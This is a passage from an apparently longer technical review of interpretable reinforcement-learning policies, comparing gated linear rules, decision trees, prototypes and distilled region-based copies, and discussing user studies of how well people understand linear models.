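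Reacher also shows why the missing detail about the gradient matters. Suppose the target is at y = 0 and the fingertip is 0.1 units directly above it. With the published coefficients, rule 8 has the highest score, 1.03, but its softmax weight is 0.27. At a gap of 0.2, the weight is 0.41. If the trained agent multiplied by this weight, the same rule would act at 27 percent of its listed strength in the first state and 41 percent in the second.

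### Does rule 3 build momentum?

Most terms in rule 3 appear to push the fingertip away from the target. Vincze and colleagues suggest that the rule "likely builds momentum" that other rules then use to reach the target.

It isn't certain that the rule does move the fingertip away. A torque turns a joint, and the direction in which this moves the fingertip depends on where the fingertip is. Put the arm's base at the origin, and suppose that a positive torque turns the arm counterclockwise. If the target has y = 0.1 and the gaps are Δx = −0.05 and Δy = −0.1, rule 3 wins and its torque on the first joint is

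2.9 × 0.1 + 4.8 × (−0.05) = 0.05

With the target at x = 0.1, the fingertip is to the right of the base, and this torque pushes it up toward the target. With the target at x = −0.1, the fingertip is to the left of the base, and the same torque pushes it down, away from the target. A reader therefore needs to know the arm's posture, as well as the sign of the coefficient on Δx or Δy, to tell whether the torque moves the fingertip toward the target.

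An experimenter could first check whether the distance to the target grows while rule 3 acts. If it does, the momentum explanation predicts that the arm will be moving faster when the gate switches to another rule, and that it will then reach the target sooner than it would have without the detour. To test this, the experimenter could restart the simulator from states where the gate selects rule 3 and force the policy to use the rule with the second-highest score instead. If the return falls, rule 3 is useful, but if it stays the same or rises, the explanation is wrong.

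A more direct test of momentum would be to restart the agent just after rule 3 has acted, keeping the arm's posture but setting its velocities to zero. The rule's benefit should disappear if it comes from building speed, but remain if it comes from folding the arm into a better posture.

The balancing penalties might also explain this rule, because they favor a gate that uses every rule, even a poor one. Their maximum of 0.7 is tiny compared with the returns on HalfCheetah, but the average return on Reacher is only −5.5. Training on Reacher might therefore produce a gate that uses all eight rules even when this leads to some bad actions. Training with a smaller penalty weight would show whether rules like this one still appear. Vincze and colleagues report none of these tests.

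### Trees fitted to the gate

To explain one choice by a linear gate, a person has to compare eight scores, each with up to 17 coefficients for Walker2d. Vincze and colleagues therefore fitted small decision trees to the trained gate to make its choices easier to understand. They took the states stored during training and recorded which rule the gate would select in each. For every rule, they trained a separate tree to predict whether the gate would select it, giving more weight to the rarer outcome. Each tree has a depth of at most three, so a prediction takes no more than three yes-or-no tests.

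Each question in a tree compares one feature, multiplied by its gate coefficient, with a threshold. The gate's borders are usually slanted because they depend on several features at once. For example, rule 3 beats rule 1 where y is greater than Δy/6, and a tree that tests y and Δy separately can only approximate this line with steps. The gate also always selects exactly one rule, whereas two trees may output yes for the same state, or all eight may output no.

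A tree may test features that barely affect its rule's score, because whether the rule wins also depends on the other seven scores. On the poster by Vincze and colleagues, the tree for rule 1 tests the target's x coordinate and the sine of the first arm's angle, neither of which has a large coefficient in that rule's score.

Vincze and colleagues show the trees without reporting how often they agree with the gate. Plain accuracy would be misleading, because if each rule acts in an eighth of the states, a tree that always answers no is right 87.5 percent of the time. It would be better to combine the eight answers into one choice and count how often it matches the gate's. This should be done on states that the finished agent visits, because many of the stored states come from early in training, when the agent behaved differently.

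The trees don't control the arm, so they are post-hoc explanations of a gate that is already readable. If the trees replaced the gate without lowering the return, a person could trace every choice through short tests of single features.

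## Gates built from trees, prototypes and regions

The trees that Vincze and colleagues fitted to SMOSE's gate only describe its choices. In other agents, a tree makes the choice, or the gate compares the current state with a short list of stored states. Some researchers train such gates on reward, as with the HyperCombinator. Others first train an ordinary neural network and then look for regions in which linear rules can copy it.

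### Control trees

Paleja, Niu and colleagues, in *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Continuous Control*, put a linear rule at each leaf of a decision tree and trained the whole tree with SAC. They call this an Interpretable Continuous Control Tree (ICCT). At each branching point, the policy compares one feature with a threshold and goes left or right. The rule at the leaf it reaches computes the action. A tree with eight leaves needs three comparisons to choose a rule, whereas SMOSE's gate needs eight weighted sums.

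One of their trees lands a simulated spacecraft. If the left leg is off the ground, the horizontal velocity is above −0.07 meters per second and the angular velocity is above zero, the tree applies this rule:

main engine = 2.1 × angle + 0.2

side engines = 9.8 × angle − 0.5

A person can read both the response and the reason for choosing it, which is the assignation transparency that the HyperCombinator lacks.

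A strict comparison has no useful gradient, for the same reason as the HyperCombinator's one-hot choice. Earlier researchers therefore trained soft trees, in which each branching point computes

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(w · x − b)))

Here w is a list of weights, b a threshold and α the steepness. The left branch gets a share p of the decision and the right branch gets the rest, so the action blends all the leaves. After training, the researchers kept only the largest weight at each branching point and sent the whole decision down one branch.

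This conversion can reverse a decision. Suppose the weights are 0.6 and −0.5, the features 0.5 and 0.9, the threshold 0.1 and the steepness 1. The weighted sum minus the threshold is 0.3 − 0.45 − 0.1 = −0.25, so the soft tree gives the left branch 44 percent and the right branch 56 percent. The strict tree keeps only the first weight, which gives 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so it takes the left branch. *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2022), an earlier paper on ICCTs, warns that the converted tree is inconsistent with the policy the agent learned.

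Paleja and colleagues avoid the mismatch by making the tree strict throughout training:

1. At each branching point, a softmax compares the absolute sizes of the weights, and the tree keeps only the feature with the largest one.
2. A second softmax compares α(wx − b) with zero, and the tree takes the branch with the higher value.
3. At the leaf, the tree repeats the selection in the first step to choose a fixed number of features for each action's linear rule.

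In the backward pass, all of these choices use the straight-through estimator, so the gradient flows through the softmax values.

The researchers tested the trees on six tasks, with five random seeds each. In three of the tasks, one self-driving car must keep traffic flowing among simulated human drivers on a single-lane ring, a multi-lane ring or a figure-8 road. The table compares soft trees, the same trees after conversion, ICCTs and a large network.

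| Task | Features | Soft tree | Converted after training | ICCT, all features in each rule | ICCT, two features per action | Large network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted Pendulum | 4 | 1,000 | 84 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Lunar Lander | 8 | 289.0 | −126.6 | 300.5 | 258.4 | 298.5 |
| Lane Keeping | 12 | 469.7 | −39,826.4 | 476.6 | 458.5 | 478.2 |
| Single-lane ring | 44 | 120.1 | 97.9 | 120.7 | 121.9 | 121.7 |
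| Multi-lane ring | 66 | 1,243.8 | 639.6 | 1,248.6 | 1,280.4 | 1,011.9 |
| Figure-8 | 28 | 1,010.9 | 245.5 | 994.1 | 1,088.6 | 1,104.3 |

Conversion after training lowered the score on every task, while strict training scored almost as well as a soft tree. On the traffic tasks, rules with two features also did better than rules with all 28 to 66. Most of those features describe other cars, and a short rule may be easier to learn because it leaves them out.

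Paleja and colleagues report that ICCTs outperform neural networks by 33 percent on the multi-lane ring. This figure matches a comparison with the average of three networks, one of which has only 221 parameters and scored 646. The best of the three scored 1,239.5, only about 3 percent below the best tree. The two-feature tree is still much smaller than the large network, with 205 parameters compared to 83,458.

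Adding Gumbel noise to the trees' choices made the trees perform worse. On Lane Keeping, ICCTs with one feature per rule scored 437.6 without the noise and −853.4 with it. The HyperCombinator also trains with Gumbel noise, but only in the actor update. The noisy trees apparently also used the noise when choosing actions, since their scores changed when the researchers made them strict. In a tree, the noise can also change which feature a branching point tests from one step to the next.

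None of the six tasks has more than two actions, so the results don't show whether a small tree can coordinate a cheetah's six motors. Testing one feature at a time may be a handicap there, because such tests can only approximate a slanted border in steps.

The team also used an ICCT to drive one of 14 small physical robot cars on a figure-8 course. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023), an extended version of the work, adds a user study and two driving tasks based on real lane layouts.

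### Prototypes from real states

In the 2020 mixture by Akrour and colleagues, the gate compares the robot's state with a few prototypes, which are states that the robot visited during training. Each prototype comes with a fixed list of motor commands, so the experts are even simpler than linear rules. The policy blends them:

wᵢ = cᵢ × exp(−τ × dᵢ²)

action = (w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …) / (1 + w₁ + w₂ + …)

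Here dᵢ is the distance to prototype i, aᵢ is its action and cᵢ is its learned weight, while τ sets how quickly a prototype's influence fades with distance. The 1 in the denominator is the weight of a default action of zero.

Suppose two prototypes have actions of 1 and −1, both have a weight of 10, and τ is 1. If the squared distances are 0.5 and 1.5, then w₁ is 6.07, w₂ is 2.23 and the action is 0.41. If the squared distances are 9 and 10, the default action has 99.8 percent of the influence and the robot does almost nothing. A person can therefore use the default's share to tell when the state is unlike any prototype. A HyperCombinator has no such signal, because its gate selects a rule with full weight even in a state unlike any in training.

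The algorithm can adjust the actions and weights by gradient, but not the prototypes, because slightly altering a state might produce one the robot could never be in. Instead, it alternates gradient updates of the other parameters with a random search for prototypes to replace with recently visited states. The search favors swaps that leave each state close to one prototype and far from the next nearest, and rejects any that would change the policy too much at once.

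To check whether this complication was worthwhile, Akrour and colleagues also trained the prototypes by gradient. With an extra constraint to keep the agent exploring, at least one of two standard algorithms earned a higher return than their method on each of the four walking and running robots. But some of the prototypes trained this way showed robots whose limbs passed through each other, and the researchers couldn't relate the experts to the gait.

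They tested the method on seven tasks, with 25 runs each, against small neural networks trained with PPO and with TRPO, an older algorithm that also limits each policy update. With the largest number of prototypes they tried, it beat PPO on five tasks and TRPO on two. With the smaller numbers of prototypes, which are easiest to inspect, it lost to both networks on every task. Ten prototypes were enough for the Ant to walk, with 378 parameters compared with the network's 6,544, but the Walker never learned to walk, even with 40 prototypes.

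To see what an expert did, the researchers placed the robot in the prototype state and ran the attached action for five time steps. A Hopper with ten prototypes relied on three: one pushed off, one rotated the ankle in the air and one handled the landing. But when the researchers trained with so few prototypes from the start, the robot at best learned not to fall over. An agent may need more prototypes to learn a gait than to perform it, which is a reason to train with extra prototypes and prune them later.

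Two things limit the policy's readability. Its action is a blend of the listed actions, so it usually matches none of them, as with the 0.41 in the example. The distance also depends on the features' scales, as the size of a coefficient does. Akrour and colleagues suggest learning a better measure of distance, as long as people can still interpret it.

This method appears as Metric-40 in SMOSE's comparison with earlier interpretable methods. Akrour and colleagues ran their locomotion tests in PyBullet, a simulator whose robots are heavier and, by their account, generally harder to control than MuJoCo's. If the Metric-40 scores came from their plots, SMOSE's lead on Hopper and Ant is based on scores from different versions of the tasks.

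### Programmatic trees on Cheetah run

Wabartha and Pineau compared the HyperCombinator with π-PRL, a tree learner by Wenjie Qiu and He Zhu. π-PRL assigns a probability to each possible tree and alternates between updating these probabilities and training the trees' parameters. It then extracts the most likely tree and fine-tunes it. To make the comparison fair, Wabartha and Pineau gave each leaf a linear rule and let each branching point use every feature.

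On Cheetah run, π-PRL's average return stayed below 400 over 15 million time steps, and its best run peaked at 450. HC8 scored about twice as high after one million steps.

This result is weak evidence of what trees can do, because π-PRL ended up with a tree that had no branches. Its policy was a single linear rule, much like a HyperCombinator whose gate has collapsed. The training algorithm, TRPO, may also have contributed to the result. When Wabartha and Pineau used TRPO to train an ordinary network with two layers of 256 units, its return leveled off just below 400 after ten million steps.

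They therefore ran π-PRL with SAC eight more times, using soft trees up to six or nine levels deep. Soft trees blend the actions of all their leaves, so they can represent more behaviors than strict trees. After the first 200,000 steps, π-PRL still appeared to perform worse than HC8.

The rerun is better evidence for the HyperCombinator, but it covers only the task on which Wabartha and Pineau tuned their own design. π-PRL was run with the same settings, which may not suit it, and used half its million steps to choose a tree. A comparison with ICCTs, which are strict trees trained directly with SAC, would be more informative, but neither team reports one.

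### Voronoi regions fitted to a network

Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2025), in *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies*, start from a trained network and divide the state space into Voronoi cells. Each cell contains all the states closer to its center than to any other cell's center. A linear rule in each cell copies the network.

This gate is closely related to SMOSE's. If d is the ordinary straight-line distance from state x to center c, then

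d² = |x|² − 2c · x + |c|²

The first term, |x|², is the same for every center, so the nearest center is the one with the highest value of 2c · x − |c|². This score is linear in x, so the borders between regions are flat. Deproost and colleagues instead sum the absolute differences between features, which can bend the borders, but the gate still consists only of a list of states.

The method begins with one cell and adds or removes others as it learns:

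1. The trained network controls the agent for one episode. Each state and action goes to the cell with the nearest center, and every cell's rule trains on its own examples.
2. At regular intervals, the algorithm goes through the episode again and tracks each rule's average error since the agent entered its cell. If the error exceeds a limit and the state is far enough from the center, that state becomes the center of a new cell.
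3. Less often, or in one task at every second such interval, the algorithm compares the rules of neighboring cells. If no coefficient differs by more than a threshold, it removes one of the two cells.
4. In the final iterations, the cells stay fixed and only the rules continue to train.

The first test was a navigation task with two features, where the agent must reach a corner without entering a pit. The copies scored 12.7 on average, compared with 16.6 for the network. The published example has 13 cells. About one in seven episodes scored far below the rest, averaging −8. The researchers suggest that there were too few cells around the pit or that the rules in those cells were too simple.

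In the other test, the underpowered car between two hills, the copies matched the network, with averages of 93.53 and 93.48. The best copy has 32 cells, while a 2026 follow-up needed only three for this task.

The published coefficients suggest that many of the 32 rules are redundant. With x as position and v as velocity, two of them are

force = −0.707x + 0.454v + 0.585

force = −0.216x + 0.673v + 0.916

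The two rules look different, but each gives a force of 1.00, the motor's limit, at the center of its own cell. Of the 32 rules, 26 give at least 95 percent of full force at their centers, in either direction. The copy is close to the "push left" and "push right" policy described earlier, and its performance depends mainly on where the force changes direction.

The merging test can miss this because it compares coefficients instead of actions. The car's speed never exceeds 0.07, so a difference of 1 in the velocity coefficient changes the force by at most 0.07. But the coefficient difference is more than three times the merging threshold of 0.3, so the algorithm keeps both cells.

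Deproost and colleagues acknowledge that a cell's borders are hard to interpret because they depend on all the neighboring centers. They also expect problems when there are many features, because finding the nearest center takes longer and distance becomes a poor measure of similarity. They suggest that a future version should define regions using one feature at a time, as trees do.

### ORCAID's slanted trees

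*ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) also copies a trained network, but divides the states using an oblique tree with linear rules at its leaves, like those Ren and colleagues fitted to predictive controllers.

To collect examples, ORCAID runs the network, groups the visited states into clusters and samples new states near the cluster centers. This keeps frequently visited states from dominating the examples and gives the copy examples of what the network would do in states slightly different from those it usually visits.

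At each branching point, the algorithm searches for the split that minimizes the mean squared error of two linear regressions, one on each side, that imitate the network. It tries random slanted splits first and refines the best one if the error is still too high. At the leaves, it drops any feature that has a tiny coefficient or barely improves the fit.

The algorithm then tries to merge pairs of adjacent regions by fitting one regression to each pair. It accepts the merge if the error stays below a limit, or if the error in each region rises by less than 5 percent. A merged region can wrap around another one, which SMOSE's linear gate doesn't allow.

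For the car between two hills, this leaves two rules. With both features scaled to lie between 0 and 1, they are

force = 0.8x + 0.4, if any of three linear conditions holds

force = 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9, if none of them holds

The first force is always positive and the second always negative, so one rule again pushes right and the other left. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues report that these two rules perform as well as the original network. ORCAID probably needs so few rules partly because it merges by prediction error. Most of the explanation is in the three conditions, which are short enough to read, unlike a HyperCombinator's gate.

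The last stage is DAgger (dataset aggregation). The copy controls the agent, and the original network supplies the action it would have taken in each state the copy reaches. ORCAID adds the states where the two clearly disagree to its examples and refits the tree, repeating this until the copy stops improving or agrees with the network.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tested ORCAID on nine tasks, from the car to the Hopper and Half Cheetah. They compared it with ordinary decision trees and two other rule learners, Cubist and RuleFit, all of which also used DAgger. ORCAID kept at least as much of the network's return as the others on almost every task. Cubist did slightly better on Half Cheetah, but the difference was within the margin of error and its model was larger. Ordinary trees and RuleFit sometimes kept less than 75 percent of the network's return.

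The researchers also used the extracted rules to find flaws in the network. They mirrored a rule, for example by changing a response to leaning left into a response to leaning right, and let it override the network in the mirrored region. On Half Cheetah, 14 percent of these attempts raised the return, by 2.9 percent at best. Ordinary trees did about as well there, raising the return in 19 percent of attempts, by 2.6 percent at best.

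The ORCAID paper judges readability by counting parameters and having six language models rate the rules, and leaves a study with people for later. The models preferred ORCAID to ordinary trees on the seven simpler tasks. On Hopper and Half Cheetah, where a readable policy is hardest to obtain, they were evenly split and gave the trees slightly higher average ratings.

### Copying a network or learning from reward

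Small copying errors can accumulate over an episode. Suppose the copy makes a serious mistake with probability ε at each step and never recovers from one. A mistake at step t then spoils the remaining T − t steps, so the expected loss over an episode of T steps is at most about

εT² / 2

With ε at 0.0001 and T at 1,000, the loss is 50 steps, and doubling the episode's length quadruples it. If the copy recovers from each mistake within ten steps, it loses only about one step per episode. Akrour and colleagues cite the quadratic growth in loss as a reason to train simple policies on reward. They add that a simple policy may need a different strategy, such as crawling instead of running, and it can't learn to crawl by copying a runner.

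Wabartha and Pineau's failed attempts to copy a trained agent on Cheetah run fit this argument. They trained three SAC agents with two layers of 1,024 units and chose the best as the teacher. They took the million states it had encountered during training, labeled each with the action the fully trained teacher would take, and trained students with one layer of 32 units to predict these actions. They tried two batch sizes and four strengths of L1 penalty, with five seeds per combination. The students got better at predicting the teacher's actions, but no combination averaged a return of more than about 120.

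Small size alone can't explain the students' failure, although the researchers suggest that it led to errors in key states. The four-unit networks that Wabartha and Pineau trained directly on reward averaged about 400. A much smaller network could therefore score several times as high as the students on the cheetah task if it was free to find its own way of running.

They also trained the student on states it reached itself. After every 80 updates, the student ran ten episodes, trained on the resulting 10,000 states, and went back to the teacher's data. This didn't help, but the procedure is weaker than DAgger because it doesn't keep the student's states in the dataset, so later training may have undone what the student learned from them. The researchers also tested only one combination of settings.

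The experiments by Paleja and colleagues give a cleaner comparison. Every tree in the table has fixed actions at its leaves instead of linear rules. The first column of scores is for trees trained to copy a large network, the second is for trees trained to copy with DAgger as well, and the third is for ICCTs trained on reward.

| Task | Copy | Copy with DAgger | Trained on reward |
|---|---|---|---|
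| Inverted Pendulum | 155.0 | 776.6 | 984.0 |
| Lunar Lander | −285.5 | 184.7 | 192.4 |
| Lane Keeping | −359.0 | 395.2 | 374.2 |
| Single-lane ring | 123.2 | 121.5 | 120.5 |
| Multi-lane ring | 503.2 | 1,249.4 | 1,271.7 |
| Figure-8 | 831.1 | 1,113.8 | 1,003.8 |

Plain copying failed badly on several tasks, even though most of the trees it produced had 256 leaves. With DAgger, trees of at most 32 leaves beat the reward-trained trees on three tasks and lost to them on the other three. The main problem with plain copying on these tasks was which states the trees learned from.

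Policies for legged robots seem harder to copy with trees. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) reports that trees with up to 1,024 leaves performed about as well as their teachers in most environments, but much worse on HalfCheetah and Walker2D. The paper's explanation is that even 1,024 leaves were probably too few.

ORCAID's results partly address this objection. It succeeds on Half Cheetah, which has as many features and motors as Cheetah run, so an easier body doesn't explain the success. Its linear rules also fit the network more closely than fixed actions would, and its use of DAgger addresses the drift that may have caused the 32-unit students to fail. However, most of the other eight tasks are much simpler, and none involves a robot with more than six motors.

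The Half Cheetah result also doesn't show that eight copied rules would be enough. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues let their trees grow until the error on new states stopped falling, whereas HC8's number of rules is set in advance. They also measured each copy against its own teacher, trained with DDPG, an older algorithm than SAC. A copy can keep most of a mediocre teacher's return and still run much more slowly than HC8. A direct test would fit ORCAID to a strong SAC agent on Cheetah run, limit it to eight rules and compare its return with HC8's.

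An agent can also combine copying a teacher with learning from reward. Wabartha and Pineau mention training a student on the teacher's actions and on reward at the same time, and Lopez-Miguel and colleagues propose training the extracted rules further in the environment. A copied tree would give the agent a readable gate from the start, and training on reward could then adapt the rules to work within the limits of a short list.

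## Tests of whether people understand linear rules

Wabartha and Pineau argue that the HyperCombinator is readable by pointing to its structure and to their own reading of trained agents. They didn't test whether other people could use the rules. Vincze and colleagues also rely on their own reading of SMOSE's rules.

Even experts can misread a linear rule. For Reacher, Vincze and colleagues infer that the gate selects rule 7 when the target's y coordinate is negative and the fingertip is well above the target. The published scores are

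rule 7: −2.5y + 6.4Δy

rule 8: −2.6y + 10.3Δy

If y is negative and Δy is positive, both terms are larger for rule 8. Rule 7 would therefore never act in those states, unless the small coefficients missing from the published scores change the outcome. An outside reader who tried to predict which rule would act might have noticed this.

### What a study could measure

The most direct test is to ask people what the agent will do next. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants read a text explanation of a simulated rescue agent and predicted its next move.

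Another test is whether people can identify what in an agent's surroundings caused it to fail. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a randomized trial of this with 70 people, 37 of whom received explanations.

Researchers can also time people as they predict a rule's action or look for its faults. They often collect ratings of trust or clarity, but a person can find a rule clear and still predict the wrong action. Someone may also calculate an action correctly without noticing that it is a bad one.

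### Apartment prices and visible coefficients

The best evidence on linear rules comes from outside robotics. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 people for *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Its simpler version was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

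The other version kept these coefficients and added six features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. The researchers mostly chose apartments for which both versions gave the same rounded price. They randomly assigned people to the two-feature or the eight-feature version, with the coefficients either visible or hidden. A fifth group had no model.

After ten practice apartments, participants saw twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

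People who saw the two-feature model's coefficients were the best at guessing its predictions. Those who saw all eight coefficients were the worst, behind even the groups who saw no coefficients. The researchers had not planned this last comparison, but their second experiment gave the same result.

People did not rely on the model more when they could read it. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-feature rule followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model with hidden coefficients followed that model's predictions. People with any model did better than people without one, but they would have done better still by copying the model's predictions.

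The last two apartments tested whether people would notice a mistake. One had a single bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, so the two-feature model gave

3 × $350,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000

The model gives too high a price because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom, no matter how few bedrooms there are. People who could see the model's coefficients corrected the price less than people who could not.

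The effect was small. The published statistics imply that seeing the coefficients moved participants' estimates about $37,000 closer to the wrong price and explained only about 1 percent of the variation between participants. For the other unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the groups didn't differ significantly in how far their estimates were from the model's.

The later experiments tested when the effect occurs.

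| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Did visible coefficients reduce correction of the three-bathroom price? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original design | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before hearing about the model | No |
| 4 | 800 | Some people received a warning about unusual apartments | Yes without the warning, no with it |

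Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the coefficients overloaded people with information and made them overlook the odd combination of rooms. People may also have anchored on their own guess of the model's prediction, and those who understood the model well guessed higher. Anchoring on that guess can't be the whole explanation, because the effect still appeared in the fourth experiment, where people weren't asked to guess.

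The coefficients did help the researchers, who designed the unusual apartments by noticing the large coefficient on bathrooms and working out where it would cause errors. An engineer who studies a robot's rules before deployment is in a similar position, but an operator who reads coefficients while watching the robot is more like the participants.

### Longer models and partly hidden ones

The number of features may matter less for other tasks. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020), people used explanations to decide which of two models was more accurate. The number of features had no detectable effect on their success, and the simplest type of explanation, a linear model, worked best.

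*Partially Interpretable Estimators (PIE)* (2021) provides evidence on whether people accept a hidden component in a model. Participants rated a model with six visible contributions and a hidden one as easier to understand than a fully visible linear model with 14 features. The hidden part supplied 10 percent of the prediction, and ratings fell when it supplied 40 percent.

This result gives the HyperCombinator only limited support. The differences in ratings were small, and the study measured how easy the models seemed, not how well people used them. In addition, the hidden part of the model in the study only added to the prediction, whereas a hidden gate can replace every coefficient at once, so its influence has no comparable limit.

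### People tracing tree policies

Studies in reinforcement learning have mostly tested how well people understand decision trees. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019) gave 15 people three policies for balancing a pole on a cart: a decision tree, a list of if-then rules and a simplified neural network. Participants predicted each policy's decision in five states, then rated how usable and interpretable the policy was.

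Participants worked faster with the tree and the list, and rated both higher than the network. The paper reports no accuracy scores, so it doesn't show whether the faster answers were correct.

The researchers removed the network's activation functions and reduced its weights to binary values to spare participants tedious arithmetic. Without activation functions, a network computes a linear function, so the study effectively compared trees with a linear rule. However, the rule's layered layout may have made it harder to follow than a single row of coefficients. When participants saw the full network afterwards, they said they would have given up on it.

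Paleja and colleagues came closer to testing a gated linear policy. In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, they asked 34 people to calculate a self-driving car's actions from a control tree, a written version of the tree and a neural network. With each format, participants calculated the car's acceleration and lane change for three inputs.

Participants were more accurate with the tree than with the network. They were faster with both the tree and the text, and rated both as more interpretable. Results were about equal for the tree and the text, so the drawing was not essential.

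Practice didn't help. People were fastest and most accurate on the first input, perhaps because they grew tired later or because the first situation involved fewer cars. A picture of the traffic didn't help either.

The result is evidence that people can understand short linear rules when a readable gate selects them. The team's trees for one of the two driving tasks, based on a stretch of the I-94 highway, had at most eight leaves and used one or two features per action. A HyperCombinator's rules for the Cheetah run task are much longer, and its gate is unreadable. It is also easy to do better than a neural network when people have to calculate the network's output themselves.

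The most recent study is *ReShap*, in which Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) describe a method for copying game-playing agents. They asked 50 people to infer a tree's action in four Ms. Pac-Man states and recorded accuracy, response time and trust. They didn't test their linear copies on people.

The tree's features are 16 numbers that a neural network extracted from the screen, and nobody knows what each one represents, so a participant could trace every branch correctly without learning why the agent turned left. The published questions also don't match the published tree. They give values for features 2, 4 and 12, mostly in the thousands, but the tree begins by comparing feature 13 with 0.81. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) describes a user study in almost the same words, so the two papers may report the same experiment, and the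 questions may have been written for an earlier tree.

### Program size and running time

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) propose two substitutes in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. They use the time a computer needs to calculate one action to estimate the effort of working it out by hand, and the program's size in bytes to estimate the effort of reading the whole policy. The two measures can differ because a large decision tree takes a long time to read but uses only one branch per action.

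Ordinary software runs some calculations much more efficiently than others, which would distort the comparison, so Kohler and colleagues rewrite each policy as a plain Python program that spells out every multiplication and comparison. For example, a linear policy for the car between two hills computes three weighted sums and picks the action with the highest sum, much as SMOSE's gate picks a rule. Before this rewriting, policies of the same type got almost the same measurements even if one had far more parameters than another.

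The team copied trained networks into about 40,000 small policies, including linear rules, trees and small networks. No type had the best balance of return and readability on every task. A small network did best on Lunar Lander, and a tree did best on the video game Pong. Trees ran faster than networks, but networks could be shorter than trees with a similar number of parameters, so the comparison also depended on how readability was measured.

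Some fairly simple policies also passed the team's HalfCheetah threshold, a return of 3,000. The large SAC network scored much higher in the SMOSE experiments, with a return of 11,810.

Kohler and colleagues support their measures by noting that the measures lead to conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies, in which people found trees easier to understand than equation-based models. They didn't test the policies on people. They also left open how much it helps if many of a policy's coefficients are zero.

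The result for a gated policy depends heavily on whether one counts the gate. The table applies the idea to a robot with 17 features and six motors. It counts parameters instead of bytes or seconds and leaves out parameters used only for exploration.

| Policy | Parameters used for one action | Parameters in the whole policy |
|---|---|---|
| HC8, if the reader is told which rule acts | 108 | 822 |
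| HC8, including its gate | About 2.1 million | About 2.1 million |
| SMOSE with eight rules | 252 | 1,008 |
| SAC network with two layers of 1,024 units | About 1.1 million | About 1.1 million |

HC8 would probably rank as less readable than the SAC network it is meant to improve on if its gate were counted. If the gate were left out, HC8 would rank as more readable than SMOSE, even though only SMOSE lets a person work out which rule will be used. Neither ranking measures how much it helps a reader to know the rule without knowing why it was selected.

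Size and running time also don't measure how people respond to a model when they read it. The apartment model is the same program whether its coefficients are visible or hidden, but people noticed its mistakes at different rates in the two cases. Replacing "knee angle" with "feature 7" would hardly change either measure, but it would make a rule much harder to interpret.

### What the experiments imply for gated policies

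The apartment experiments suggest that few people could predict a cheetah's torques by reading a rule, since eight coefficients for a single output were already too many. Predicting actions this way is more realistic for cartpole, which has five coefficients per rule. For larger robots, a computer could do the arithmetic and display each feature's contribution to the action, leaving readers to judge whether the action makes sense.

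People might still overlook an unusual state while studying the contributions. The warning in the fourth apartment experiment suggests adding an alert for such states. The prototype policies of Akrour and colleagues provide a signal that could trigger this alert, but a HyperCombinator would need a separate detector.

### A study with the gate shown and hidden

A direct test could use HC8 on Cartpole swingup. Researchers would randomly assign people to three groups and ask them to predict the agent's push in a series of states. One group would see all the rules with the active one marked, and another would see the same rules without the mark. A comparison group would see only examples of earlier states and actions. Everyone would have a calculator and some practice with feedback.

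The three-rule example from earlier shows how much error a hidden gate could add to people's predictions. In that state the rules give actions of 0.29, −0.10 and 0.60, and the policy uses the third. A person who knows which rule applies can calculate the action exactly, while someone who calculates all three and picks one at random will be off by 0.34 on average.

The difference between the two groups that see the rules would measure how much knowing the gate's choice improves people's predictions. If people without the mark did no better than the comparison group, the coefficients alone would be of little use for prediction. If they did almost as well as people with the mark, they might have learned where each rule applies, or the rules might give similar actions, which researchers could check by comparing the rules' outputs.

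People who see the active rule can predict the policy's action by arithmetic, so good predictions alone would be little evidence that they understand the rule. They would predict equally well if the rule simply said "push left" or "push right". The study should therefore also ask how the push would change if, for example, the pole leaned 0.1 radians further. Some of these changes should cross into a region where a different rule applies, so that even someone who reads the original rule correctly would get the wrong answer by using it.

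To test whether people can find faults, the researchers could reverse the sign of one coefficient in some agents and make the gate choose the wrong rule in others. Participants would say whether each agent had a fault and, if so, whether it was in a rule or in the gate. Some agents should have no fault, so that the researchers can count false alarms. Half the participants should judge each movement before they see any coefficients, because forming an opinion first may have helped people in the third apartment experiment.

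Such a study would need more than 400 people in each group, many more than the earlier studies of tree policies, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one for the three-bathroom apartment. The researchers could then repeat it with a SMOSE agent and show some participants the gate's scores, to test whether people can use a linear gate to predict which rule the agent will use.
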